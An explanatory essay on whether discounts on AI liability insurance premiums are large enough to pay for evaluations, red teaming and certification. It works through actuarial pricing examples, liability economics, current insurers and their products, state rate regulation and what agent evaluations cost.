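# Whether AI insurance premium discounts are large enough to fund safety work

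## How could an insurance discount pay for safety work?

AI insurance covers companies against losses that AI systems cause. For example, a customer-service agent might promise a refund that its owner never offered, a coding agent might delete a client's database, or a chatbot might give advice that leads to an injury and a lawsuit. The buyers fall into three groups with different risks. Vendors sell products built on a model, often one made by another company. Deployers use AI in their own business. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose models.

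Many people in the young AI insurance market hope that it will also make AI safer. If an insurer charges less for a safer system, its customers have a financial reason to make their systems safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, calls premium signals "a key tool insurers have for driving safety improvements". Its lead author works for an AI insurance company. The blueprint recommends that insurers reward customers whose systems do well in evaluations, which are technical tests of how a system behaves, including deliberate attempts to make it fail (red teaming). It also recommends that insurers take account of certification, a formal statement, after an independent audit, that a system or company meets a standard. Whether the reward is large enough to pay for the safety work depends on how the insurer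 calculates the premium.

### What a premium pays for

In an invented example, a vendor of AI agents buys a policy with a premium, the price of one year's cover, of $100,000. The retention, the part of any loss that the vendor pays before the insurer pays anything, is also $100,000. The limit, the most that the insurer will pay, is $5 million. Only two losses are possible. Each year there is a 5% chance of an $800,000 loss, of which the insurer would pay $700,000, and a 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss, of which the insurer would pay the $5 million limit. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives $35,000 and $25,000, so the expected loss, the amount the insurer expects to pay on average, is $60,000 a year.

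In most years the insurer pays nothing on this policy, and in a bad year it pays fifty times the premium. Across several thousand such policies, though, claims should come to about 60% of premiums, a percentage called the loss ratio.

The other $40,000 has to cover everything else. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, start from what *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin) calls the fundamental insurance equation. In the version taught at a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar (CAS, 2014), a premium equals losses plus the cost of handling claims, the insurer's other expenses, and profit. The other expenses include brokers' commissions, taxes, salaries and the work of assessing applicants. Profit also has to cover the cost of capital. An insurer that collects $100,000 and may owe $5 million needs money in reserve, and the investors who supply it want a return, such as the annual dividend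 that *Premium Foundations*, an open actuarial textbook, gives as an example.

American figures show how the shares fall out in practice. According to NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, property and liability insurers earned $719.1 billion in premiums in the first nine months of 2025. Losses took $427.0 billion of that (59%), claims handling $64.7 billion (9%) and other expenses $189.3 billion (26%), which left an underwriting gain of $37.7 billion (5%). The gain varies a great deal. Over the same months of 2023 these insurers lost $30.0 billion on underwriting, a gap that they can fill for a time from the income on their investments. (The official loss ratio for 2025, 68.4%, counts claims handling as part of losses. The 60% in the invented policy does not.)

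### The break-even premium

A discount here means the percentage by which a tested or certified system's premium falls below that of an otherwise identical untested one. The saving in dollars is the discount times the premium, so the work that earns the discount pays for itself once

break-even premium = annual cost of the work ÷ discount.

To cover the cost of a $50,000-a-year certification, a 10% discount has to apply to an annual premium of at least $500,000, a 25% discount to at least $200,000, and a 40% discount to at least $125,000. Discounts of 25% and 40% are about the largest that advocates cite from older kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues give up to 25% for cyber policies and up to roughly 40% for nuclear ones.

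The calculation should use the annual cost of the safety work and only the part of the premium to which the discount applies. A company should spread the cost of a one-off engineering project over the years for which it earns the discount, but count the full cost of quarterly tests every year. If it pays $500,000 for a broad liability programme, of which $50,000 is for AI risks, the relevant premium is $50,000.

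### How large a discount can an insurer afford?

The insurer's own costs limit the discount, even though the formula sets no maximum. Suppose that testing and the resulting repairs lower the probability of each loss in the invented policy by a quarter. The insurer's expected loss drops from $60,000 to $45,000. How far the premium can then drop depends on the other $40,000 of the premium.

| | Before testing | After testing, if expenses scale with premium | After testing, if expenses are fixed |
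|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $60,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Expenses, capital and profit | $40,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Premium | $100,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 |
| Affordable discount | – | $25,000 (25%) | $15,000 (15%) |

Some costs do scale. A broker's commission is usually a percentage of the premium, and so are premium taxes. Others do not: reading an application takes as long for a safe company as for a reckless one. *Underwriting Profit Models*, a 1985 paper in the Casualty Actuarial Society's proceedings, makes this division explicit, with one term for expenses proportional to the premium and another for the rest. If L is the expected loss, F the fixed expenses and r the fraction of losses that testing removes, the division leads to

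largest affordable discount = r × L ÷ (L + F).

The break-even discount is r if no expenses are fixed, and r times the loss ratio if all of them are. An insurer that breaks even therefore cannot sustain a percentage discount larger than the percentage fall in expected loss. A realistic discount lies between the two columns. It is about 21% if we split the hypothetical premium in the NAIC proportions, assume that claims-handling costs fall along with claims, and guess that half of the other expenses are fixed.

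Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that would give relatively large discounts for safety work. They multiply severity, probability and exposure by factors for the type of system, the sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once, and then divide by one minus the profit margin. Because the formula multiplies these terms, reducing the probability by a quarter reduces the premium by a quarter. Their own account of the market suggests that some costs will fall by less than this. Three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, and a defect in one of those models could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. An insurer that covers such losses must hold capital to pay for them, and it can release little of that capital when one vendor tests its own agent.

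Small policies look unpromising when the two formulas are combined. A $50,000 certification would need a 50% discount on the $100,000 policy to pay for itself. To justify that discount, testing would have to remove half of expected losses if expenses scale, or five-sixths if expenses are fixed.

An insurer can offer a discount above the ceiling for a while, to win customers or collect data. It can also offer a discount that has little to do with the effect of the testing. If the companies that apply for certificates are already careful, they will have fewer claims even if certification does nothing, and an insurer can profitably charge them less. That discount may well cover the fee, but it doesn't make the companies any safer.

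More often, the insurer will probably stay well below the ceiling, because it does not know r. In the invented policy, 5.5% of customers have a claim each year, and testing reduces this to about 4.1%. By the usual statistical conventions, an insurer would need to observe about 3,800 tested and 3,800 untested customers for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AI systems change a great deal in the time it takes to collect such a record. Trout and colleagues therefore want to base prices on the tests themselves, using red teaming to indicate how bad a failure could be and evaluations under ordinary conditions to indicate how often failures happen. The proposal is sensible, but the insurer would then need to know whether test scores predict claims.

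### What liability already does without a discount

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent harm even without insurance. The economics of discounts is largely about how insurance affects that incentive. The old worry was that insurance destroys it, because people take less care once someone else pays for the loss, a tendency economists call moral hazard. The primary analysis, *On Liability and Insurance* by the Harvard Law School economist Shavell (1982), examines how liability and insurance together affect the incentive to reduce accidents, both when insurers have information about their customers' behaviour and when they do not.

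Shavell restated the argument with round numbers in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). A company faces a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability. A precaution that costs $1,000 would lower the chance to 7%, saving $3,000 in expected liability, so it is worth taking. Suppose the company buys full cover at a price equal to its expected loss, with nothing added for expenses. If the insurer can see whether the company takes the precaution, the premium is $10,000 without it and $7,000 with it, so the company spends $1,000 to save $3,000. If the insurer cannot see, the premium is $10,000 either way, and the company does not take the precaution because it would spend $1,000 and get nothing back.

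Even without a discount, the insurer can give the company a reason to take the precaution by selling it less cover. With a policy for only $60,000, the company bears the remaining $40,000 of any loss. The precaution then saves it an expected $1,200 (3% of $40,000), which is still more than the $1,000 cost, so the company takes it. The insurer now faces a 7% risk and can charge $4,200. Retentions work the same way. Shavell also mentions that an insurer able to check a customer's care only after an accident can write a policy that pays nothing if the customer neglected a required precaution.

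Without insurance, the precaution saves the company $3,000 in expected liability. If the company is insured at a price that follows its own risk (risk-based pricing), the precaution saves it $3,000 in premium instead. The discount therefore restores the incentive that insurance would otherwise have removed, but doesn't make it any larger than it would be without insurance.

The invented vendor is in the same position. Its losses average $90,000 a year, including the parts below the retention and above the limit. The vendor bears $30,000 of this and the insurer bears $60,000. Cutting the probabilities of loss by a quarter reduces average losses by $22,500 a year. If the premium is flat and ignores testing, the vendor saves $7,500 of this and the insurer saves $15,000. Risk-based pricing passes the insurer's $15,000 to the vendor through a lower premium. An uninsured vendor with enough money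 to pay its own losses would save the full $22,500 without needing a discount.

*Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2026) points out that Shavell's 1982 analysis assumes insurance costs nothing to run, whereas administration takes 30–40% of the premium in most markets. When the insurer adds its expenses as a percentage of the expected loss, a precaution saves the policyholder the fall in expected liability plus that percentage of it. The invented policy adds two-thirds, so a $15,000 fall in expected liability saves $25,000, as in the generous column of the table. A well-priced policy can therefore reward care slightly more than liability without insurance does, but only to the extent that the insurer's expenses actually fall.

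An insurer can give a discount for care only if it can observe that care, which is a large assumption for AI. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model a company whose software diagnoses patients and whose insurer observes the resulting losses but not the effort that went into preventing them. The contract can therefore set only a premium and the share of losses covered, and cannot offer a discount for effort. Evaluations and audits matter to insurance because they make some of that effort visible, though probably unevenly. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that insurers can readily link premiums to a safety device whose presence is easy to verify, but have much more trouble with conduct, such as how well a utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant. An AI insurer can likewise confirm that an agent has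 no permission to move money more easily than it can establish whether anyone reads the agent's logs carefully.

Ge and Zhu also divide losses into those that the company's effort can reduce and those that come from the system's unpredictability, which no effort can prevent. This lowers the maximum discount. If half of the expected loss comes from unpredictability, a company that eliminates half of the rest has earned a 25% discount.

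### When a discount adds something new

Risk-based insurance pricing gives a company the same incentive to invest in safety as liability without insurance, provided the company is solvent and knows its own risks. If either condition fails, a discount can give the company a stronger incentive than liability alone would.

A company with $20,000 in assets can lose no more than $20,000, however large the judgment against it. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution saves society $3,000 but saves such a company only 3% of $20,000, or $600, so the company will probably not take it. If the company has full cover from an insurer that can observe its care, the precaution saves it $3,000 in premium, which gives it an incentive that liability alone could not.

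The company does not want the policy, because full cover costs $10,000 and 80% of that pays for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Shavell proved in 1986 that, where liability does not depend on fault, companies below a certain level of assets buy no cover, and that this level is higher when insurers cannot observe how much care a company takes. So a discount would make the most difference to the companies with the least reason to insure. A law would have to require them to buy insurance, or a customer would have to refuse to sign a contract without proof of it. But if insurers cannot observe care, compulsory full cover leaves a company with no reason to take any.

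Neither insurance nor liability rewards safety work that reduces a possible loss but still leaves it larger than the policy limit and the vendor's assets combined. Suppose the hypothetical vendor has $2 million in assets, and better engineering would cut its possible loss from $10 million to $8 million. The insurer would pay its $5 million limit either way, so the premium would not change, and the vendor would go bankrupt either way.

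A discount might also correct a company that misjudges its risk. A manager who thinks an accident is nearly impossible will ignore the threat of liability, but will notice $25,000 off a bill. This helps only if the insurer judges the risk better than the company does, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. Trout and colleagues compared two surveys. In one, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The surveys covered different questions and different people, so the gap is only weak evidence that insurers are too relaxed. Customers do not seem to be widely complacent, since some 60% of business leaders in another survey said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors.

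The remaining case is that discounts could inform companies about which safeguards work, and in the long run this may be the best case. An insurer sees the accidents of thousands of companies, while any single company sees few or none. If those claims show that one safeguard prevents losses and another does not, the insurer can pass this on by setting a different discount for each, which a finance department can use. But the insurer must have the knowledge first. According to Trout and colleagues, as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover, which exists only because older policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. An insurer that has never asked which of its customers run agents has no record of what makes agents fail.

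An insurer also bases its premium on what the customer will have to pay, which may be much less than the harm. If only half of the victims can identify the cause of their injury and sue, the expected liability is half of the harm, and so is the premium saving from preventing it. Shavell treats this escape from liability as a separate source of weak incentives, and it would remain even if insurance were compulsory and perfectly priced.

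### Three tests for a discount

People who say that discounts will "pay for safety" can mean three different things, and a discount may pass one of these tests but fail another. The fee test, which is the easiest to pass, is whether the discount covers what the company pays for the evaluation, audit or certificate. The engineering test is whether it also covers the work that the testing calls for, such as repairing the faults it finds, building monitoring and paying people to run it. The margin test is whether the discount leads the company to do anything it would not otherwise have done.

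Suppose the hypothetical vendor gets the full $25,000 discount. The certificate costs $20,000 a year, and the engineering behind it costs $60,000. The discount would cover the certificate with $5,000 left over, but it would fall $55,000 short of the combined $80,000 cost.

The margin test depends on what else the vendor gains. The vendor saves $7,500 in losses that the policy does not cover. If the certificate also wins a contract worth $50,000 a year in profit, the benefits without the discount are $57,500 against costs of $80,000, so the vendor does not do the work. The discount raises the benefits to $82,500, which makes the work worth doing. A discount that covers less than a third of the cost can therefore determine whether the vendor does the work. If the contract is worth $100,000 instead, the vendor would do the work anyway, and the insurer's $25,000 only adds to the vendor's profit.

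## What do AI policies cost today, and what discount does testing earn?

The $100,000 premium in the invented policy was a convenient round number. To work out what a discount would save a real company, we need a real premium. These are hard to find because insurers quote each customer separately and don't publish price lists.

### Who sells AI cover, and to whom

Only a few companies sell affirmative cover, meaning insurance that expressly covers losses caused by AI. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a 2026 article by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes most of them. The oldest product is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. It works much like a warranty, paying if a model's accuracy drifts below an agreed threshold or if its output is discriminatory.

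Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that insurers at Lloyd's authorise to write policies on their behalf. In January 2026 it raised its limit to $25 million per company (Armilla, 2026). It also caps cover at $5 million for any one model, so a vendor whose whole business depends on one model can buy only a fifth of the maximum. Its customers range from growing AI companies to Fortune 1000 companies, and the policy covers wrong answers, agents' mistakes, leaked data and damage to other people's property.

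The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies an agent against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then offers insurance backed by the insurer Beazley. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has an AIUC employee as its lead author. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which says its platform runs more than three million voice agents for work such as customer support and sales. Testudo, a third Lloyd's coverholder, bases its underwriting on records of AI lawsuits. Its chief executive told Ross (2026), a reporter for S&P Global, that Testudo can quote within an hour from "high-level factors" about the customer's business, application and model supplier.

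Two products are for smaller businesses. HSB, an American subsidiary of Munich Re, launched cover in March 2026 for injuries, property damage and advertising claims that arise from a customer's use of AI. One of HSB's examples is a cleaning robot that runs into a shopper. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, the cover needed regulators' approval, and HSB supplies it only through other insurers, which add it to their own policies.

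Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced an AI liability policy in November 2026. It covers a business's own losses as well as claims from others (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). A business could lose money if its accounts agent paid cancelled orders, or if its quoting agent got stuck in a loop and ran up usage charges. Sales start on January 1, 2027 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*).

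The highest limit Trout and colleagues report for a standalone AI policy is $50 million. They consider this 10 to 100 times too low for the largest companies' deployments, and they describe current products as expensive and scarce.

Many technology companies buy ordinary technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which pays when a product fails and costs a client money. Insurers such as Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox will add an AI clause to it. Proeve writes that they base the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without evaluating the model. Vouch's *How Much Does Business Insurance Cost for AI Companies* lists similar factors, including the company's stage, its rate of spending and the coverage limits its contracts require. Under pricing based on these factors, a year of red teaming would not by itself lower a vendor's premium.

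### What the policies cost

The closest thing to a price list is AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026*, from a website that does not name its authors. It puts a policy with a $5 million limit at $15,000 to $45,000 a year. For large deployers buying limits of €15 million or more, AgentInsured gives a premium in the low to mid six figures. It calls this an illustrative observation and adds that the market has no standard rate schedule.

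The smaller policy would cost $3,000 to $9,000 per million dollars of limit. If "low to mid six figures" means €100,000 to €500,000, the larger one would cost about €7,000 to €33,000 per million at a €15 million limit. Each extra million of limit usually costs less than the one before, because large losses are rarer than small ones. The bigger customers may be much riskier, but the price ranges are too imprecise to tell.

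No reliable figure is public. If the lower range is roughly right, the invented vendor's $100,000 premium for a $5 million limit is somewhat high, and a 25% discount would save a real vendor about $4,000 to $11,000 a year.

### Why there is so little premium to discount

Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) describe "tiny bits" of affirmative insurance in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect it to grow as cyber insurance did, and they put the cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion in the United States alone.

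The consultancy Deloitte has forecast $4.8 billion a year in AI insurance premiums by 2032, and *Insuring the AI age* (2025), by the large insurance broker WTW, quotes a forecast of about $4.7 billion. AIUC expects a far larger market, though it has the most to gain from one. On Deloitte's figure, a 25% discount would be worth $1.2 billion a year across all the companies that buy AI cover. That is a substantial sum, but it is six years away and assumes that every policyholder qualifies.

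AI coverage may also never have its own premium. WTW cites Anat Lior, a scholar of AI insurance, who says insurers expect to absorb AI risks into their mainstream products once they have more data. An AI discount would then be one adjustment among many to the price of a general liability or cyber policy.

Most AI cover is currently silent, meaning it comes from policies that don't mention AI, so there is no AI premium to discount. Suppose a vendor pays $50,000 for technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. Its insurer set that price expecting $30,000 in ordinary claims. The vendor then launches an agent, which adds $4,000 in expected losses that the premium doesn't account for. If testing and repairs remove a quarter of those losses, the insurer saves $1,000, or 2% of the premium. It still expects to pay $3,000 more in claims than it planned for, so it has no surplus to return as a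 discount.

A vendor in this position might even regret asking for a discount, because it has to tell the insurer about the agent, and the insurer may then raise the price or add an exclusion. Timothy Zeilman, head of product development at HSB, told Snape in *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs* that insurers often did not contemplate these risks when they wrote and priced the policies.

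Insurers are now removing some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study by two RAND researchers of insurers' filings with state regulators. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and liability policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader AI exclusion for its specialty policies, which extends to a company's public statements about AI. Regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions filed so far, according to Trout and colleagues.

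The law firm Fenwick sees the same narrowing in cyber, tech E&O, directors' liability and employment policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* warns that a company may hold several policies, none of which covers an AI loss in full. EPC Group, a technology consultancy, reports that Beazley and QBE still cover AI losses but have begun to cap them at around 10% of the policy limit. A $5 million policy would then pay at most about $500,000 for an AI failure, and safety work could lower only the part of the premium that pays for that cover.

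An insurer that excludes all AI claims has no reason to offer a discount for AI testing, because testing doesn't change what it expects to pay. The company bears any AI losses itself and, if it is solvent, liability gives it the full incentive to prevent them. It may also decide not to use AI at all. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies will hold back from a technology they cannot insure.

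Exclusions could help in the longer run. Trout and colleagues quote Munich Re's head of AI insurance, who predicts "repurchase demand" from companies that want their cover back. HSB's plan depends on this demand, and Zeilman hopes that insurers that exclude AI will then add HSB's cover for their customers. Many companies would see a price for AI risk for the first time, and insurers can hardly offer a discount before they have worked out a price.

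### Will companies pay for separate cover?

The best evidence on demand is a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, a research body run by the insurance industry. Armilla cites its finding that 90% of the buyers saw a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Trout and colleagues add that more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

The ten per cent is a share of what these companies already pay. A company that spends $200,000 a year on the insurance in question would add $20,000 for AI, and a 25% discount on that would be worth $5,000. Some respondents said they would pay more than 10%, but saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to paying. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the risk but that the conversation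 about budgets will be harder.

Armilla says that large corporate buyers have started to demand AI insurance in their contracts with vendors, though it sells this insurance and so has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, a vendor with a deal waiting on proof of cover will care much more about getting the policy quickly than about a few thousand dollars off its price.

### Advertised discounts

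Most promises of a discount don't include a figure. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's prices would reflect how safe a system is, and co-founder Rune Kvist compared this to car insurance. The British trade association techUK and several consultancies also say that good governance lowers premiums. These claims are plausible, but they would be true whether the discount was 2% or 40%.

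Kovrr, which sells software for measuring risk, advertises savings of up to 20%, which would be $9,000 on a $45,000 premium. But Kovrr is promoting its own product and does not set the premium, and "up to 20%" would be accurate even if only one customer saved that much. Trout and colleagues cite the 25% and 40% discounts from older kinds of insurance only as targets for AI insurers.

There seems to be no public record of an insurer giving a discount for AI testing. RAND found no standalone AI policy, and therefore no discount on one, among the filings for the regulated American market. A discount is also hard to observe because of how insurers sell these policies. Every Armilla policy includes an independent certification of the AI system, and AIUC certifies before it insures, so neither has otherwise similar, untested customers who pay full price. Testudo and the ordinary tech E&O insurers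 quote without testing anyone, so they have no tested customers to compare.

Cowbell comes closest to having a system that could produce visible discounts. It scores each applicant on how well the business monitors its AI tools (observability), how much authority it gives them (autonomy) and what controls it applies (governance). Customers that use Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT can connect those tools to Cowbell's scoring. Bacudo does not report how much a good score lowers the price. The scores are also based on how a business supervises its agents, not on tests of how the agents behave.

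### How a test result could change the price

The most detailed proposal for turning test results into premiums is the pricing formula from Trout and colleagues. Written out, it is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Accumulation accounts for losses that hit many customers at once. The numbers below are invented for an agent that answers a financial company's customers.

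| Term | Before testing | After testing and repairs | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | $40,000 | $36,000 | Past incidents and red teaming |
| Probability per conversation | 0.5 in a million | 0.4 in a million | Evaluations under ordinary conditions |
| Exposure | 1 million conversations | 1 million conversations | Usage records |
| System factor | 1.2 | 1.0 | Safeguards and permissions |
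| Sector factor | 1.25 | 1.25 | Industry |
| Accumulation factor | 1.2 | 1.2 | Models of shared failures |
| Premium, with a 10% profit margin | $40,000 | $24,000 | |

Test results affect the premium through severity and probability. In this example, red teaming shows that the agent will approve very large refunds, so the company sets a cap, which lowers the average claim by 10%. Evaluations under ordinary conditions lead to repairs that make incidents 20% less frequent. The system factor also falls because the company now requires a person to approve unusual payments. Together, these changes earn a 40% discount, worth $16,000.

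Part of that discount may be an error. If the evaluators tested the whole system, including the person who approves payments, then the lower probability already reflects the approval step, and the system factor counts it a second time. Without the change in the system factor, the discount is 28%. Trout and colleagues recommend adjusting for features that correlate with risk even where their exact effect is hard to measure. That is reasonable when there is no test, but an insurer that also has test results needs to avoid giving two discounts for the same safeguard.

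Under the formula, the premium also depends heavily on factors unrelated to safety work. A company that used the same agent half as much would pay half the premium, a bigger saving than all the testing in the table achieved. Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure use directly, for example by counting the requests a company sends to its model provider. Prices would probably become more accurate, and light users would stop subsidising heavy ones. But a large gap between two companies' premiums would then be weak evidence of how carefully either had tested its agent.

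The weakest step is converting the test score into the probability of a claim. Suppose an evaluation finds that the agent gives a wrong answer in 2% of conversations, or 20,000 times a year. The formula uses the number of claims, which in this example is one every two years, so only one wrong answer in 40,000 leads to a claim. The evaluation doesn't measure that ratio, which has to come from claims data.

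An insurer can set a percentage discount without knowing the ratio if claims fall in proportion to errors. If halving the wrong answers halves the claims, a 50% improvement in the score justifies a 50% cut in the probability of a claim, whatever the starting point. But claims may well not fall in proportion to errors. The one answer in 40,000 that ends in a lawsuit is unlikely to be typical, and a company can greatly improve its average score by fixing common, harmless mistakes.

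Proeve has not seen a public demonstration that any AI test score predicts losses. He points out that a measured error rate changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business context. He also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which wrote in a June 2026 report that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose." Evaluations are supposed to show how often losses will happen, but Zeilman writes that this is still highly uncertain, although insurers can begin to model how large a loss might be.

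Lawsuits do not fill the gap yet. In a database that RAND examined, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. The other 99 covered all other issues, across all industries and kinds of system. There are few precedents for the kind of claim a customer-service vendor is trying to prevent when it tests its agent for false answers.

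Proeve argues that test evidence is no longer independent when the insurer is also the evaluator, as at Armilla and AIUC. Trout and colleagues see an advantage in the insurer's involvement, because an insurer that trusts a bad test has to pay the resulting claims, while an ordinary testing firm does not. Their argument is stronger for an insurer that risks its own money. Armilla and AIUC sell policies backed by other insurers' capital, so how well the argument applies to them depends largely on whether their own income falls when claims rise.

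Some insurers may not want to inspect their customers' systems too closely. Proeve recalls from his time at a cyber insurance agency that finding a weakness in a customer's network and failing to act on it could expose the agency to a claim. Customers worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute. Trout and colleagues suggest offering "meaningfully lower premiums" to companies that give evaluators deeper access. The discount would then pay customers for sharing data as well as for any reduction in risk.

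### What regulators allow

In the United States, state law can also limit a discount. Insurers licensed by a state, called admitted insurers, generally have to file their rates with that state's regulator. State laws forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that charges two similar companies different prices must be able to point to a difference in expected losses or costs.

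A filed rate would be too rigid for many businesses, so states also let insurers file a schedule-rating plan. This lets an underwriter adjust the filed rate for features of the individual customer, such as the quality of its management, staff training and safety programme. The underwriter must record the reasons for any adjustment. Many states cap the total adjustment at 25% in either direction, but the cap varies by state and type of insurance.

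If the filed premium is $10,000, a 25% cap allows prices between $7,500 and $12,500. An insurer that gave a tested company the maximum credit and an untested one the maximum surcharge would charge the tested company 40% less. But AI testing has to share that range with everything else on the schedule, so a company that already gets 20% off for good management and a clean workplace can earn only another 5% for testing. The insurer could instead file a separate discount for certified AI systems, outside the schedule, but it would have to justify the discount's size to the regulator, and there are almost no claims data for doing so.

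Surplus lines insurers are exempt from most of this. They cover risks that admitted insurers do not want, and they can generally set prices and wording without a regulator's approval. In exchange, a broker usually has to try the admitted market first, and customers lose the protection of the state fund that pays claims when an insurer fails. Cowbell will sell its policy this way, and American customers usually buy Lloyd's cover this way too. HSB's product, which other insurers add to their regular policies for small businesses, is sold in the admitted market.

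Rate regulation would not stop most of the insurers that now specialise in AI from offering a 40% discount if they thought it was justified. Regulation would matter more if AI cover moved into mainstream policies, as WTW expects. The lack of constraint also makes claims about discounts harder to check, because surplus lines insurers do not have to disclose their rates in a public filing.

### Better terms instead of a lower price

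An insurer can reward testing without changing the premium. It can lower the retention, raise the limit or insure a company it would otherwise turn away.

In the invented policy, lowering the vendor's retention from $100,000 to $50,000 would make the insurer pay $50,000 more on the $800,000 loss, which has a 5% chance of happening in a year. The insurer's payment on the $10 million loss would stay the same, because that loss exhausts the limit either way. The lower retention is therefore worth $2,500 a year on average, the same as a 2.5% discount. Raising the limit from $5 million to $10 million is worth much more, an average of $24,500 a year, because the insurer would pay $9.9 million of the larger loss instead of $5 million, and that loss has a 0.5% chance of happening in a year.

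An insurer would normally charge for that increase, so testing may earn only the right to buy it. Unlike a discount, a lower retention or a higher limit also reduces the vendor's incentive to prevent losses.

The largest reward for testing is probably getting cover at all. ElevenLabs presents rigorous testing as the basis of its policy, and AIUC certifies a system before insuring it. EPC Group says the new AI insurers, including Armilla and Testudo, insure only companies with documented evidence of good governance. That is hard to reconcile with Testudo's offer to quote within an hour from a few facts about the business, and EPC Group has an interest in companies preparing such evidence. Some insurers require tests and others do not, so a company that fails one insurer's test may still find cover elsewhere.

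If an insurer requires testing, it quotes no price for untested companies, so there is no discount to calculate. The test is worth whatever the company can do with the policy. If the hypothetical vendor needs proof of AI cover before a customer will sign a contract worth $50,000 a year in profit, the test is worth twice as much as the $25,000 discount.

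## What do evaluations, audits and safety engineering cost?

At the prices AgentInsured gives for a $5 million limit, a 25% discount would save a vendor about $4,000 to $11,000 a year. Running a small automated test once can cost under a dollar in computing, but a thorough assessment of a new frontier model probably costs millions. Fixing the faults a test finds usually costs more than the test.

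### Running the tests

The fullest public account of test costs is Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April analysis by researchers from the EvalEval Coalition. Much of its data comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on standard tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method). That is an average of $1.84 a run, or about $4,400 to put one model through all nine benchmarks once.

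Costs vary widely around that average. One run of an airline customer-service benchmark cost between $0.31 and $180, and one run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Part of the difference comes from model prices. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and the most expensive model in the comparison cost 150 times as much per input token as the cheapest. The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and controls how often it retries. A second project, Exgentic, spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks, and that the choice of scaffold was a main cause. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of the tasks right, while one that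 cost $171 got 42%.

Many small vendors sell agents similar to the airline agent, so running a comparable test once would cost them at most a couple of hundred dollars in computing. Almost any discount would cover that, but a single run is weak evidence because agents behave differently from run to run. In the best-known example, from the same family of customer-service tests, an agent's success rate dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight of eight runs. The 25% figure probably matters more to an insurer, because a deployed agent handles the same request thousands of times. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

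Researchers have shrunk older tests in which a model gives a single answer to each question. They cut the computing for one large suite by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions accounted for most of the differences. For tests of agents, the largest reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by dropping tasks that almost every agent passes or almost every agent fails. Each remaining task is a long chain of actions with its own random variation, and a tester has to run the whole chain to see the result.

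Even the shortcuts that work are of limited use to an insurer, because they preserve the ranking of models, and an insurer needs to know how often a particular agent fails. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in N runs, a tester needs about 3N runs without a failure. The agent in the earlier pricing example caused one claim in every two million conversations. Confirming that rate directly would take about six million test conversations, which would cost $60,000 at one cent each and $11 million at the leaderboard's average. The whole premium in that example was $40,000. Testers therefore use deliberately difficult conversations and estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the results, but insurers don't yet know how test scores relate to claims, which that estimate requires.

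### Certifying an agent

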